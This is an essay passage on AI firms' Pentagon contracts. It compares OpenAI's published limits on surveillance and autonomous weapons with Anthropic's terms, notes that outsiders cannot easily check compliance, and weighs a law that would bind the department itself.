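OpenAI denies that it simply agreed to what Anthropic refused. In principles published in July, it says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits sound much like Anthropic's. If they are equally strict, they have survived the change of supplier, and the department punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from a competitor. Amodei thought they were weaker, and in a February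 memo to staff that later leaked, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

Outsiders can't easily settle this, because similar wording can permit different uses depending on how terms are defined and who checks compliance. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) explains in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Even a strict contract protects a practice only if someone can detect a breach, and Anthropic's own contract didn't let it see directly how the department used Claude.

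A law binding the department itself would prevent it from seeking out a willing supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Supporters of such a law would have to get it through both chambers of Congress and past the president who ordered agencies to stop using Claude, while the department would need to block it at only one of these stages.
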